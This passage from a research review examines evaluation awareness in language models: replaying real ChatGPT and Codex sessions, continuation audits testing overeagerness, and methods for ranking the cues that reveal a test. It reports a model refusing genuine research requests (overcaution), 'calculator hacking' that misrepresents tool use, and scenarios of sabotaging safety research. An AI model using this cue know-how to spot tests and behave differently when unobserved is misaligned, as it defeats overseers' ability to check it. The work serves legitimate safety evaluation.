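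The surroundings could still explain this result, because the sabotage transcripts may also have contained more artificial details. For an everyday job, the auditor worked from the summary of something that had really happened, but for a sabotage scenario it had to invent an AI company's internal research, including experiments, datasets and colleagues. The scaffold fixed the tools and the system prompt in both cases, but not the quality of what the auditor wrote. In their explanations, the judges cited the stakes instead, but this is weak evidence, because when Ivanov asked the same models twice, they gave different reasons. The case study shows that changing the task within one scaffold restores recognition, but not that the task alone would do so if the surroundings were perfectly written.

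Kirk, Souly and colleagues followed this study with *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), which uses an improved scaffold. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that some of the models tested in that paper still voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits.

### A wider gap on newer models

AISI's finding about everyday tasks has not held up well on newer models. Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulations from real Claude Code requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 usually recognised these simulations, even with critique refinement or DISH. DISH did not raise the win rate on Opus 4.7.

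The judges are newer and probably better at judging, but the comparison also became stricter. AISI matched its two collections of tasks as a whole, while Ahlqvist and colleagues paired each audit with the session it came from, so the judge could see how the same request developed in each. This makes it easy to notice, for example, that one user moves on to another problem while the other stays politely on topic. Ahlqvist and colleagues also asked which transcript was more realistic, while AISI asked which came from an evaluation.

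### Replaying conversations from ChatGPT

Researchers can avoid most of the work of imitating real use by starting from a real conversation. Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI described this approach in December 2025 in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. Williams and colleagues developed it into Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI now uses to estimate, before releasing a model, how it will behave.

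OpenAI replays real conversations with the new model. It takes a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow such use, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model then writes a reply to replace the original. Everything before that reply is real, including the user, the topic and any earlier mistakes. Automated graders count how often the new replies contain misbehaviour, and after the release OpenAI applies the same graders to real traffic to check the forecast.

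To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.2 itself, so the model was the same in the replay and in real use. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified the finished transcripts. Other monitors checked the reasoning for statements that this was an alignment evaluation, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

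| Transcripts | Classified as evaluations | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Six groups of traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.84–76.0% |

If each classification counts as a score of 1 or 0, the AUROC is about 0.97 for separating SWE-Bench from real use and 0.499 for separating replayed conversations from real use. Real conversations were classified as tests slightly more often than replayed ones (5.38% versus 5.12%), a tiny difference, though larger than chance would normally produce in samples of more than 200,000. In its summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI says that models don't seem able to tell replayed conversations from real ones.

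That claim goes a little beyond the evidence. Equal rates of suspicion show that replay doesn't make judges more suspicious on average, but a judge who saw a real reply and a replayed one side by side might still pick the real one. The chat transcripts in this study are also nearly all real text, each with one new reply at the end, so there is little in them that could reveal the replay.

The contrast with traditional tests is very large, but we can't tell how much of it is due to the surroundings and how much to the task, because replay changes both at once. A competition problem and a user's question about a recipe differ in their content, layout and surrounding conversation. The researchers read the judge's reasoning and found that obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, seemed to drive most of its verdicts. This supports the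 format view as much as either of the others. Familiarity with published benchmarks is at most part of the explanation, since GPT-5.2 also recognised 98.9% and 99.5% of the transcripts from two tests that OpenAI keeps private.

Results for individual tests show more about the role of the task. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 99.66% of the transcripts from each of the 15 scheming tests as evaluations. Unprompted, its reasoning never mentioned an alignment evaluation in eight of the tests, but did so in 43.68% of transcripts from a test where the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the group's 10,000 transcripts, so it accounts for nearly all of the group's 26.8% average. A model that can recognise almost any test when asked may therefore bring up the subject mainly when the task concerns AI safety. The tests also differ in their surroundings,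 so this is a correlation rather than a matched comparison.

### When a replay passes but the behaviour differs

A replay that judges do not flag may still fail to reproduce real behaviour. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour after its release. One was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

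The researchers could trace errors of this kind because they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the conversations and the model both matched real use, any difference in behaviour had to come from the technical environment of the replay. Most of the largest errors came from this environment. If it had been reproduced perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating replies with a different system from the one serving ChatGPT's users, and they have since corrected this.

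This is itself a matched-task experiment that measures behaviour. It shows that surroundings can change what a model does without making it suspect a test. For example, a search tool that responds a little differently may change how often the model misuses it, without giving the model any reason for suspicion. A low rate of suspicion is therefore a poor substitute for checking a forecast against real use.

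Replay did fairly well on that check. When a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which it collects from conversations where earlier models misbehaved, predicted the direction in 7. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favours that assumption.

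Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations from OpenAI.

### Simulating the tools

Replay is much harder when the model works with tools. A single coding session can contain hundreds of tool calls, which read and change files, contact other services and sometimes fail because of temporary problems. The files, the services and the conditions that caused failures may all have changed by the time of the replay. Developers also cannot safely connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because it might do the damage that the test was meant to predict.

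OpenAI therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, write the tool results, as Petri's auditor does. The researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the shared beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one.

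With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated tool call could return the original result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

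With all four kinds of help, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would give. Each kind that the researchers tested separately improved realism, and the benefits appeared to add up.

These two figures are the clearest evidence in the dispute about everyday work. The judge saw the same user, project and request in both endings, yet it recognised the poorly simulated version nearly nine times out of ten. Better surroundings removed almost all of the difference. The result also suggests why the newer AISI-style simulations remained recognisable. Ahlqvist and colleagues' auditor had to make up the project from the user's first message, while OpenAI's simulator could look up the actual code and often the actual answer.

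Simulated tools still have weaknesses. The original session is most useful when the new model does roughly what the old one did, so surprising new actions, which a safety test most needs to catch, are the hardest to simulate. OpenAI selected only sessions for which it had the complete state of the code. The researchers also tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so the 49.5% shows that this judge could no longer find a difference, but a judge from another family might still find one. The two endings also came from different models, which makes it harder to tell what the judge was responding to when it guessed right.

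### Continuing a real session into a test

Plain replay tests only the situations that users happened to create. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tried to steer the model towards a chosen situation while keeping the benefit of a real beginning. They cut coding sessions from the public SWE-Chat collection partway through and had an auditor continue each one for up to three exchanges, playing the user and writing the tool results.

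The three continuations tested overeagerness, or doing more than the user has authorised. In the first, the model's own login fails while a colleague's valid login sits in a nearby file. In the second, the model tries to edit a file that turns out to be locked. In the third, the user asks questions but never requests a change. Lim and Neo ran each continuation on 100 sessions with each of three models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for a total of 900 audits.

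They measured realism on 90 of these audits, which came from 10 sessions. A judge compared each audit and the original, unaltered session with the same 30 other real sessions. A third of the 30 contained real misbehaviour by a coding agent, so that misbehaviour alone would not reveal an audit. The original sessions had an average realism win rate of 0.43, and the audits that continued them had 0.42. Cutting both to the same length gave 0.45 and 0.44. When the auditor built audits of the same three situations from scratch, their win rate was only 0.29.

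The audits built from scratch reverse AISI's comparison of everyday tasks by keeping the test situation fixed and replacing a real beginning with an invented one. The real beginning closed nearly the whole gap, and realism barely varied across the three situations the auditor introduced. Minor temptations that come up in ordinary coding therefore need not reveal a test, which counts against any version of the task view that covers all alignment tests.

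It is less clear how well the continuations themselves pass as real, because the judge also read the real beginning. A wholly artificial session lowered the win rate by 0.14. If the loss is proportional to the artificial share of the session, three artificial exchanges should lower it by about 0.05 after five real ones and about 0.03 after ten. The measured loss was 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.040 to a gain of 0.015. That is slightly smaller than dilution by the real exchanges would predict for short sessions, but dilution could explain it for longer ones. Showing the judge one beginning with two endings, as OpenAI did, would be a sharper test.

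The judge was also fairly lenient. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model, served as both judge and auditor, and it gave audits built from scratch a far higher win rate than Sonnet 4.5 gave standard Petri in Kissane and colleagues' study. Milder situations and less pushy auditor instructions may explain part of the difference, but a stronger judge might find faults in the continuations that this one missed.

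The tested models rarely showed suspicion. In the 900 audits, none stated that it was in a test, and a scan marked five audits as unsure, compared with one of the 100 original sessions. Two of the five came from Kimi K3 facing the locked file. It questioned whether the lock was part of a test or sandbox and said an identifier the auditor had invented looked like a "fake mocked value", so an invented detail can attract attention even in a real project.

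Some audits may have looked realistic partly because the model never encountered the temptation. Lim and Neo found that in several of the login audits, the model never ran a command that would have shown it the colleague's details. Their auditor was instructed to observe rather than push, so it did not force the temptation on the model. All the sessions also began with work by Claude Code, though none of the tested models was a Claude model. Lim and Neo note that a model may realise it did not write the earlier turns, which they call prefill awareness, and that their scan for suspicion of a test would not detect this.

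### High-stakes tasks that nobody has recorded

Replay can only reproduce situations that have already occurred and been recorded. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Unknown kinds of misbehaviour must be more common to be detected. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 conversations, so they drew conclusions only about kinds more common than roughly 1 in 35,000.

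The selection of conversations makes the problem worse. The main forecasts left out business accounts, software that uses OpenAI's models directly, Codex sessions and any conversation with an attached file. Serious professional work is probably more common in this traffic than in the chats that remained. A larger sample would still not include work that companies have not yet given to a model, such as running safety research without close supervision. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but they accept that old conversations may not reveal dangers from a new model's new abilities.

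Several researchers, including Lim and Neo, combine a real beginning with an invented test. According to Lim and Neo's account of related work, Ivanov's LURE replays a real session and adds a single request relevant to alignment, and Anthropic began some audits of Claude Mythos 5 from selected internal sessions. AISI's follow-up study instead cuts simulated sabotage sessions partway through and has the tested model continue them. A real beginning supplies a convincing user and files, but the researcher still has to invent the dangerous part. If a routine bug fix turns into a plan to disable the company's monitoring within three messages, the change of subject could be a cue. Lim and Neo's results do not show whether it is, because a locked file is an everyday obstacle.

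The four-way design has no data on real high-stakes work to compare with simulated high-stakes work, so researchers cannot tell whether models suspect sabotage scenarios because these are tests or because they would suspect any such situation. Two incidents at AISI hint at the second possibility. Souly and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some descriptions of the team's scenarios, objecting to research that involves deception. It also initially refused to help a colleague edit transcripts so that models would mistake tests for real use. Both requests were genuine, and the refusals resembled those in the simulated research tasks. Organisations that already use models for sensitive research could collect more sessions like these and compare them with simulations of the same work. They would still have no real example of a model that learns it will be replaced and could prevent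 it.

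## Which tells matter most, and why they are hard to rank

Matched experiments show that the surroundings and the task can each reveal that a model is being tested. A developer with limited time to improve a test also needs to know which specific tells to fix first, such as placeholder file names or lettered options. Researchers have tried to rank individual tells by correlating them with models' verdicts and by collecting the reasons models give. Their rankings differ, partly because the methods measure different things and partly because tells overlap.

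### Correlating features with verdicts

Pimpale, Giles and colleagues made an early attempt in *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (2025), part of the project that became the benchmark by Needham and colleagues. They collected 198 prompts and transcripts, and three of the researchers rated each for realism, from 0 (obviously an evaluation) to 1 (real use). They then asked several models 162 differently worded probe questions and averaged the answers.

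They report an average correlation of 0.8 between the models' ratings and their own. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was about 0.8 on agentic transcripts but only about 0.6 on chat. The human raters agreed less with each other (0.38 to 0.60 on chat and 0.48 to 0.67 on agentic transcripts), while the two models' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.9. Models and people therefore have similar ideas of what looks real, but these figures don't show how often either was right about where a transcript came from.

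To find out which features influenced the ratings, Pimpale and colleagues read the transcripts that models rated as unrealistic and listed the features that the models mentioned. Another model then scored every transcript for each feature, usually 0 for absent or 1 for present. Finally, the researchers used LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. With y as a transcript's realism rating and f₁ to f_k as its feature scores, LASSO chooses the coefficients b that minimise

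Σ (y − b₀ − b₁f₁ − … − b_k f_k)² + λ(|b₁| + … + |b_k|)

The first sum runs over the transcripts. The second term penalises large coefficients, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. A positive coefficient means transcripts with the feature looked more real to the model.

| Feature | Chat | Agentic work |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice options | Strongest sign of a test | |
| Typos | Sign of real use | |
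| Ethical content, such as a harmful request | Sign of a test | Sign of a test |
| Requirements that change during the task | | Sign of real use |
| Back-and-forth with the user | | Sign of real use |
| Simplified tools | | Sign of a test |
| Placeholder file names | | Sign of a test |
| Formal system prompt | Sign of a test | Strong sign of real use |

Despite the result in the last row, a formal system prompt probably does not make agentic work look real. Pimpale and colleagues had few real agentic transcripts, so they made their own with Aider, an open-source coding assistant whose system prompt happened to be formal. The effect their regression assigned to formality therefore included the effects of everything else that distinguished Aider's transcripts from benchmarks. Other rows may have the same problem. For example, the weight of placeholder paths such as "/testbed/" may be inflated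 if they mostly occurred in a few programming benchmarks.

LASSO is also unreliable when features overlap. If most multiple-choice questions are also formal, LASSO may keep one of those features and drop the other, and a slightly different sample can reverse the choice. So the researchers refitted the model on 100 random resamples and reported the features it selected most often. Resampling shows how stable the selection is within their 198 examples, but it cannot separate features that always occur together.

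A regression can also rank only the features included in it. In a comment on the post, Daniel Tan suggested that models might recognise evaluations because evaluation text is harder to predict than natural text. The researchers did not measure how predictable the text was. If he is right, some of the features in the regression may be proxies for unpredictability.

### Reasons that models give

Needham and colleagues sorted models' explanations of their verdicts into types. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) describes four of them. These are the format of the task, such as lettered options; synthetic inputs, such as mock websites or artificial names; recall of a known benchmark; and what the researchers call meta-reasoning, which is working out from the context that someone is testing a particular ability.

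Singh and Chaudhary counted these reasons in six small models. They had each model classify 400 prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain its verdict. Llama-3.3-70B then assigned each explanation to a category. Its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time. The table also includes results from a separate experiment, which measured how often a model changed its verdict from evaluation to deployment after another model had rewritten the prompt.

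| Model | Format | Synthetic inputs | Meta-reasoning | Known benchmark | Verdicts changed by rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.5% | 52.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 46.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 38.5% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 59.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5% | 58.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 30.5% | 39.0% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 40.5% |
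| Phi-3 Medium | 28.0% | 32.0% | 19.5% | 17.5% | 48.0% |

In the three smallest models, format and synthetic inputs account for at least 90% of the reasons. In Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium, they account for 60% to 66%, and the other two reasons for about a third. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that larger models rely more on context. However, they asked the models to point out "specific structural or semantic evidence", which encourages answers about format. Also, half of the prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, whose test prompts are multiple-choice questions.

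Ivanov took a more open approach in a 2025 comparison of five ways to measure evaluation awareness. He used 976 transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection and showed five models only the system prompt and the first user message. The methods gave very different pictures:

- When Ivanov asked for a yes-or-no verdict or a probability, every model except GPT-5 Mini labelled most of the real prompts as tests.
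- When he searched the models' reasoning for mentions of testing, almost everything counted as real use.
- When he asked what the user's motive was, and had another model check the answer for signs of suspicion, the verdicts were more balanced but only modestly accurate.
- When he compared how likely a reply was to begin with words such as "evaluation" or "deployment", only two models gave a usable signal. One of them was close to guessing and the other called nearly everything a test.

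Even the two direct questions often gave different results for the same prompt. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.16 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking GPT-5 Mini up to 25 times instead of 5 did not significantly improve its agreement, so the disagreement was probably not just noise. A tell that ranks first by one method may therefore rank lower by another.

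Ivanov built his taxonomy from the question about motives, which doesn't mention tests. Whenever DeepSeek R1's answer suggested a test, he had GPT-4.1 shorten its explanation to a phrase. He sorted the phrases by meaning into 200 clusters and merged those into 15, then discarded two that were reactions to the question itself. The remaining 13 fall into four broad groups:

- **Values:** moral dilemmas, stereotypes, and neutrality or toxicity on polarising subjects.
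- **Security:** attempts to find a model's boundaries or vulnerabilities, adversarial prompts, and autonomous hacking or reverse engineering.
- **Instructions:** explicit and structured reasoning tasks, conflicting constraints, artificial constraints, and the framing of a message as an assigned task.
- **Skills:** practical programming, analysis with tools in several steps, and academic or cultural research.

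Ivanov also published a tool that applies this procedure to any set of prompts, so a developer can see which features of a new benchmark a model associates with testing.

This list seems to support the task view much more than Singh and Chaudhary's does, because most of the categories concern what the user wants done. The method may explain the difference, since a model asked about motives tends to describe what someone is testing and may leave out the detail that first made it suspicious. Ivanov also recorded explanations for the real prompts that R1 mistook for tests. The taxonomy therefore shows what R1 associates with tests, even where this misleads it, and does not rank the categories by their effect.

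### Why a stated reason is not a measured cause

A model may cite the lettered options as its reason for judging that a prompt is a test, but removing them might not change its verdict. Whatever produced the verdict, the model can write a plausible explanation from general knowledge of what tests look like. Heidari and colleagues found only a weak link between models' activations and their remarks about testing, which is another reason to treat these explanations with caution.

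Singh and Chaudhary's rewriting experiment, which removed format and synthetic inputs from prompts, allows a rough check of whether the reasons models state are what cause their verdicts. Gemma 3 1B gave one of these two reasons in 96% of its explanations but changed its verdict on only 46.5% of the rewritten prompts. Phi-3 Medium gave them in 60% of its explanations and changed its verdict on 48%. If the stated reasons were the causes, the smallest models should have changed nearly all of their verdicts and the larger models fewer.

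The comparison is rough because the rewriting experiment used a different set of 200 prompts. The editing model may have left some of the cues in, which would make the stated reasons look less accurate than they were. But it also turned prompts into realistic emails, Slack messages or system logs, so some verdicts may have changed because of what it added. The experiment also had no reworded version that kept the cues, like Yang and colleagues' paraphrases, to show how many verdicts would have changed from rewording alone.

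Singh and Chaudhary also used integrated gradients to trace the two Phi-3 models' verdicts to individual words. This method moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps (50 here) and adds up how strongly each token affects the difference between the model's scores for "Evaluation" and "Deployment". The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the effect in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium, which suggests that the smaller model relies on a few conspicuous words. These results come from the model's computation rather than its own explanation, but they can't show whether format matters more than other kinds of cue, because the researchers generated the 300 prompts specifically to contain format cues and synthetic inputs.

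*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a more direct way to check a stated reason, using questions that contain a hint about the answer. The researchers sample a model's answer ten times with the hint and ten times without it. They count the hint as a cause if it raises the share of answers that agree with it by at least 50 percentage points, count it as having no real effect if the share changes by at most 15 points, and leave out cases in between. In a cue study, the researcher would ask a judge for its reason, remove the cue it named, and see how often the verdict changed. This check can still go wrong when a transcript contains several cues.

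### Removing one cue at a time

An invented example shows how. Suppose that a transcript can contain up to four cues, each equally strong, and that the judge's log-odds of a test (the logarithm of the odds) are −2 plus 2 for every cue present. With n cues,

P(eval) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 2n))

| Cues present | Log-odds | P(eval) | Increase from the latest cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 38 points |
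| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 38 points |
| 3 | 4 | 0.982 | 10 points |
| 4 | 6 | 0.998 | 1.6 points |

Removing any one of the four cues from the full transcript lowers P(eval) only from 0.998 to 0.982. A researcher who tests the cues this way may conclude that none of them matters much, even though P(eval) for the full transcript is close to 1. But adding any one of them to a bare prompt raises P(eval) by 38 percentage points.

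Both results are correct, but they are useful to different developers. Repairing just one fault will gain almost nothing if the test has all four, but a fault is certainly worth repairing if it is the only one left. This may partly explain why the many rounds of rewriting in *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* had so little effect on the score.

The small effect also takes many more answers to detect. If each judge answer is an independent yes or no, a study needs about 650 answers per version to have an 80% chance of telling 0.998 from 0.982 at the 5% significance level, but only about 20 to tell 0.50 from 0.12. A study that asks a judge 20 questions about one transcript would usually miss the small effect of removing a cue.

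Researchers who can read the judge's probabilities directly can avoid this problem by working in log-odds, since each cue in the example adds 2 regardless of the others. Log-odds don't help when cues are redundant. Suppose an invented company and a placeholder web address provide the same evidence, so either one adds 4 to the log-odds, and both together also add 4. An overly formal user separately adds 1, and the starting point is still −2.

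| Cue | Change in P(eval) when removed from the full transcript | Change in P(eval) when added to a bare one |
|---|---|---|
| Invented company | none | +76 points |
| Placeholder address | none | +76 points |
| Overly formal user | −7 points | +15 points |

Removing cues one at a time ranks the formal user, the weakest cue, first and gives the other two no weight. Adding cues one at a time ranks it last. The choice of design can therefore reverse a ranking without any change in how the judge works.

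### Designs that allow for overlapping cues

A full factorial design tests every combination of cues, so it would show that the address matters only when the company is absent. The number of versions doubles with each added cue, from 16 for four cues to 1,024 for ten. With 100 transcripts and 20 probe questions, a study of ten cues would need about two million answers, compared with 22,000 for removing cues one at a time. Paraphrased controls would add to both totals.

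Researchers can avoid testing most combinations of cues by testing a random selection and estimating each cue's average effect by regression. This works well if the cues' effects mostly add up. If cues interact, the regression needs a term for every pair that might interact, and ten cues form 45 pairs.

Removing cues in groups takes even less work. In the second example, removing the company and the address together lowers P(eval) from 0.95 to 0.27, which immediately shows that they matter. Anthropic's researchers used a similar approach when they gave Petri's auditor real prompts, tools and code together. But the researcher has to guess which cues to group, and the result doesn't show which of them was responsible. A large edit is also more likely to change the task and is harder to match with a fair paraphrase.

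A further option is to average over the orders in which cues can be added. The researcher starts from the bare prompt, adds the cues one by one, notes how much each raises the score, and repeats this for every possible order. A cue's average contribution is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. If v(S) is the score with the set of cues S present, and S contains the cues that came before cue i, then

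φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

In the example with four equal cues, each has a Shapley value of 22 points. The values add up to the whole rise from 0.12 to 0.998. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) relies on this property to divide a model's prediction among the claims behind it. In the second example, measured in log-odds, the company and the address get 2 each and the formal user gets 1. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) applies the equal split to language models, dividing the credit for a problem equally among all the models that can solve it.

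Exact Shapley values require the score for every combination, so they take as much computation as a full factorial design. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which applies them to parts of a model's mathematical reasoning, notes that the computation grows exponentially and samples a limited number of combinations instead. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* uses an approximation whose sample count grows roughly as n log n for n components, only a little faster than n.

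Some cues also exclude each other, such as multiple-choice and free-form formats, but the standard formula assumes that any set of cues can appear together. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) adjusts the weights for these cases. Another measure, the Banzhaf value, gives every combination of the other cues equal weight. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) notes that Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total effect. In the four-cue example, they are 23 points each and add up to 92, while the total rise is 88.

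Any ranking still depends on how the researcher lists the cues. If five details, instead of two, gave the judge the same information as the invented company, each would receive 0.8 and rank below the formal user, though their combined share would still be 4. A study may therefore rank "synthetic inputs" first if it treats them as one cue, but rank names, addresses and file paths near the bottom if it lists them separately.

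Pimpale and colleagues calculated Shapley values with a method called SHAP, but this doesn't solve the problem of overlap. They applied SHAP to the LASSO model, which predicts a judge's ratings from the feature scores, not to the judge itself. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is usually its coefficient multiplied by how far the feature is from its average. If the regression overstated formality's effect because of Aider, the SHAP values would overstate it too.

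### Factorial experiments on evaluation cues

Many cue studies still test one change at a time. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), for example, puts only one of several notes before an otherwise identical prompt. Researchers have run some factorial experiments on evaluation cues, but these either tested few cues or used repairs that changed many things at once.

Devbunova's dataset, which Nayan and colleagues also used, crosses exam layout with the true source of a prompt. Layout is the only cue in this design, because the source is what the judge has to recognise. The Petri studies tested pairs of repairs separately and together, but each repair changed too many details to show which individual cues matter most.

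Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues came closest to ranking individual cues by experiment. They randomly varied 12 features, but goal conflicts, threats and hints of human review had similar effects. They also counted how often models mentioned testing unprompted, and the same cues might rank differently if researchers instead asked judges whether an interaction was a test.

*Decomposing and Measuring Evaluation Awareness* (2026) goes further towards a general tool. Heidari and colleagues describe it as a benchmark of paired safety and capability tasks with trigger factors that researchers can switch on and off independently. They report that models in the study were more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations. That fits the prominence of ethical content in Pimpale and colleagues' regression and of moral dilemmas in Ivanov's taxonomy.

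A single ranking of cues may not fit all models, because even an open announcement of testing, which is about as strong as a cue can be, helped some models and hurt others. When Nayan and colleagues told models in a system prompt that they were being tested, 21 of 35 became worse at telling evaluations from real use and 14 became better. The AUROC fell by 0.102 for Phi-4 and rose by 0.077 for Llama 3.2 3B. The models that worsened most had been trained to follow instructions, and Nayan and colleagues suggest that such models tend to give the announcement too much weight.

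## How far results depend on the judge, the question and the source of the transcripts

The effect of a cue depends on which model acts as the judge, how the probe question is worded and which transcripts represent real use. Li and colleagues designed EvalDetectBench to measure and reduce the influence of these choices. Some of these effects are as large as the differences between models that the benchmark is meant to detect.

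### Twelve judges and 746 transcripts

EvalDetectBench has 746 transcripts, of which 413 come from 29 evaluations and 333 from deployment. The largest deployment source is DataClaw, a tool programmers use to publish their sessions with coding agents. The other sources include public chats and donated conversations. For the agentic evaluations, each judge takes the test and then judges its own transcripts, whereas Needham and colleagues gave every judge the same fixed set of transcripts.

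Li and colleagues scored 12 judges released between April 2025 and March 2026.

| Developer | Judges | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.76, 0.87 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | One open-weight model each | 0.78–0.81 |

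Newer judges scored higher than older ones in all three closed-weight model families. Part of Anthropic's rise may come from model size, since Haiku is its line of small models. OpenAI's rise is modest, and the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 may be due to chance, which can move an AUROC of 0.80 by about 0.03 in either direction with this many transcripts. Google's rise of 0.11 is well beyond that range.

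A judge can also score above 0.5 on this collection by using only the format of the transcripts. About 76% of the evaluation transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the deployment transcripts. A judge that labelled every chat as evaluation and every agentic session as deployment would score 0.60.

Some of the labels are disputable. Prompts from HackAPrompt, a contest in hijacking models, count as evaluations, but 20 of Anthropic's red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers, count as deployment. Real Toxicity Prompts, a dataset for testing whether models produce toxic text, supplies transcripts for both categories. A judge that labels one of these deployment transcripts an evaluation loses points for a reasonable answer. If a tenth of the deployment transcripts looked exactly like evaluations, an otherwise perfect judge would score only 0.95.

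Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored 13 benchmarks separately, and their pooled P(eval) was above 0.83 on every one. Petri's simulated audits had the lowest average, but their P(eval) varied by judge: 0.97 with Gemini, 0.91 with Opus and 0.62 with GPT-5.4. A developer who used only GPT-5.4 would think Petri far more convincing than one who used only Gemini would.

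### Choosing probe questions for each judge

Needham and colleagues picked five probe questions that worked well with GPT-4.1 and were cheap to run, then used them with every model. Li and colleagues wrote and collected 20 questions and searched for the best set for each judge. Of the 20, 17 ask directly whether the transcript comes from a test or from real use. The other three are indirect, such as one that asks whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone.

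The researchers had each judge answer all 20 questions about a fifth or so of the transcripts. For each judge, they then tried every set of up to five questions (21,699 sets) and kept the one with the highest AUROC.

Choosing the best set of questions for each judge raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with the fixed set. Of the six closed judges used to compare the methods, three gained noticeably and three gained nothing. No question suited all six. One question, which asks whether the interaction mainly benefits someone who needs a task done or someone assessing the model, was in the best set for five judges, but GPT-5.4's answers to it were no better than guessing. A ranking based on one fixed set therefore partly reflects how well the questions suit each model.

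When 21,699 sets are tried on so few transcripts, some will do well by luck. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing the chosen sets on transcripts they had not used for selection. The sets still reached 0.91 with Sonnet 4.6, 0.90 with Opus 4.6 and 0.82 with GPT-5.1, and did about as well as the old set with GPT-5.4, so luck doesn't explain most of the gain. The 12 main scores may still be slightly too high, because they cover the full collection, including the fifth used for selection.

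It is less clear what the selected questions measure. The search favors any question that separates the two groups of transcripts, whatever the reason. One of the indirect questions asks whether the exchange seems to have arisen naturally, through spontaneous phrasing or an informal tone. The search selected it for four of the six judges, but a judge could answer it from style alone, without considering whether anyone was testing a model. Selecting questions this way can therefore lead to the same difficulty that format causes for linear probes.

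GPT-5.4's answers about SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, depended heavily on the question. It labelled all of the SWE-bench transcripts as evaluations (1.00) when asked whether the interaction came from a benchmark or a production setting, but none of them (0.00) when asked whether the motive was to get a practical task done or to measure performance. Both answers are defensible, because SWE-bench takes its problems from real software projects. Of the other three questions, one also gave 0.00 and the others gave 1.00 and 0.89. The average of 0.58 comes from confident answers that conflict, though on its own it could be mistaken for uncertainty.

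How researchers present the transcript also affects the results. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, Anthropic asked the model at the end of a transcript how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation, and let it reason before answering. AUROC was lower when Anthropic instead took the probability of a one-token answer without reasoning, and also when it quoted the transcript inside a single user message. Souly and colleagues put both transcripts in a single message for their pairwise comparisons, which may have understated what the judges could recognise.

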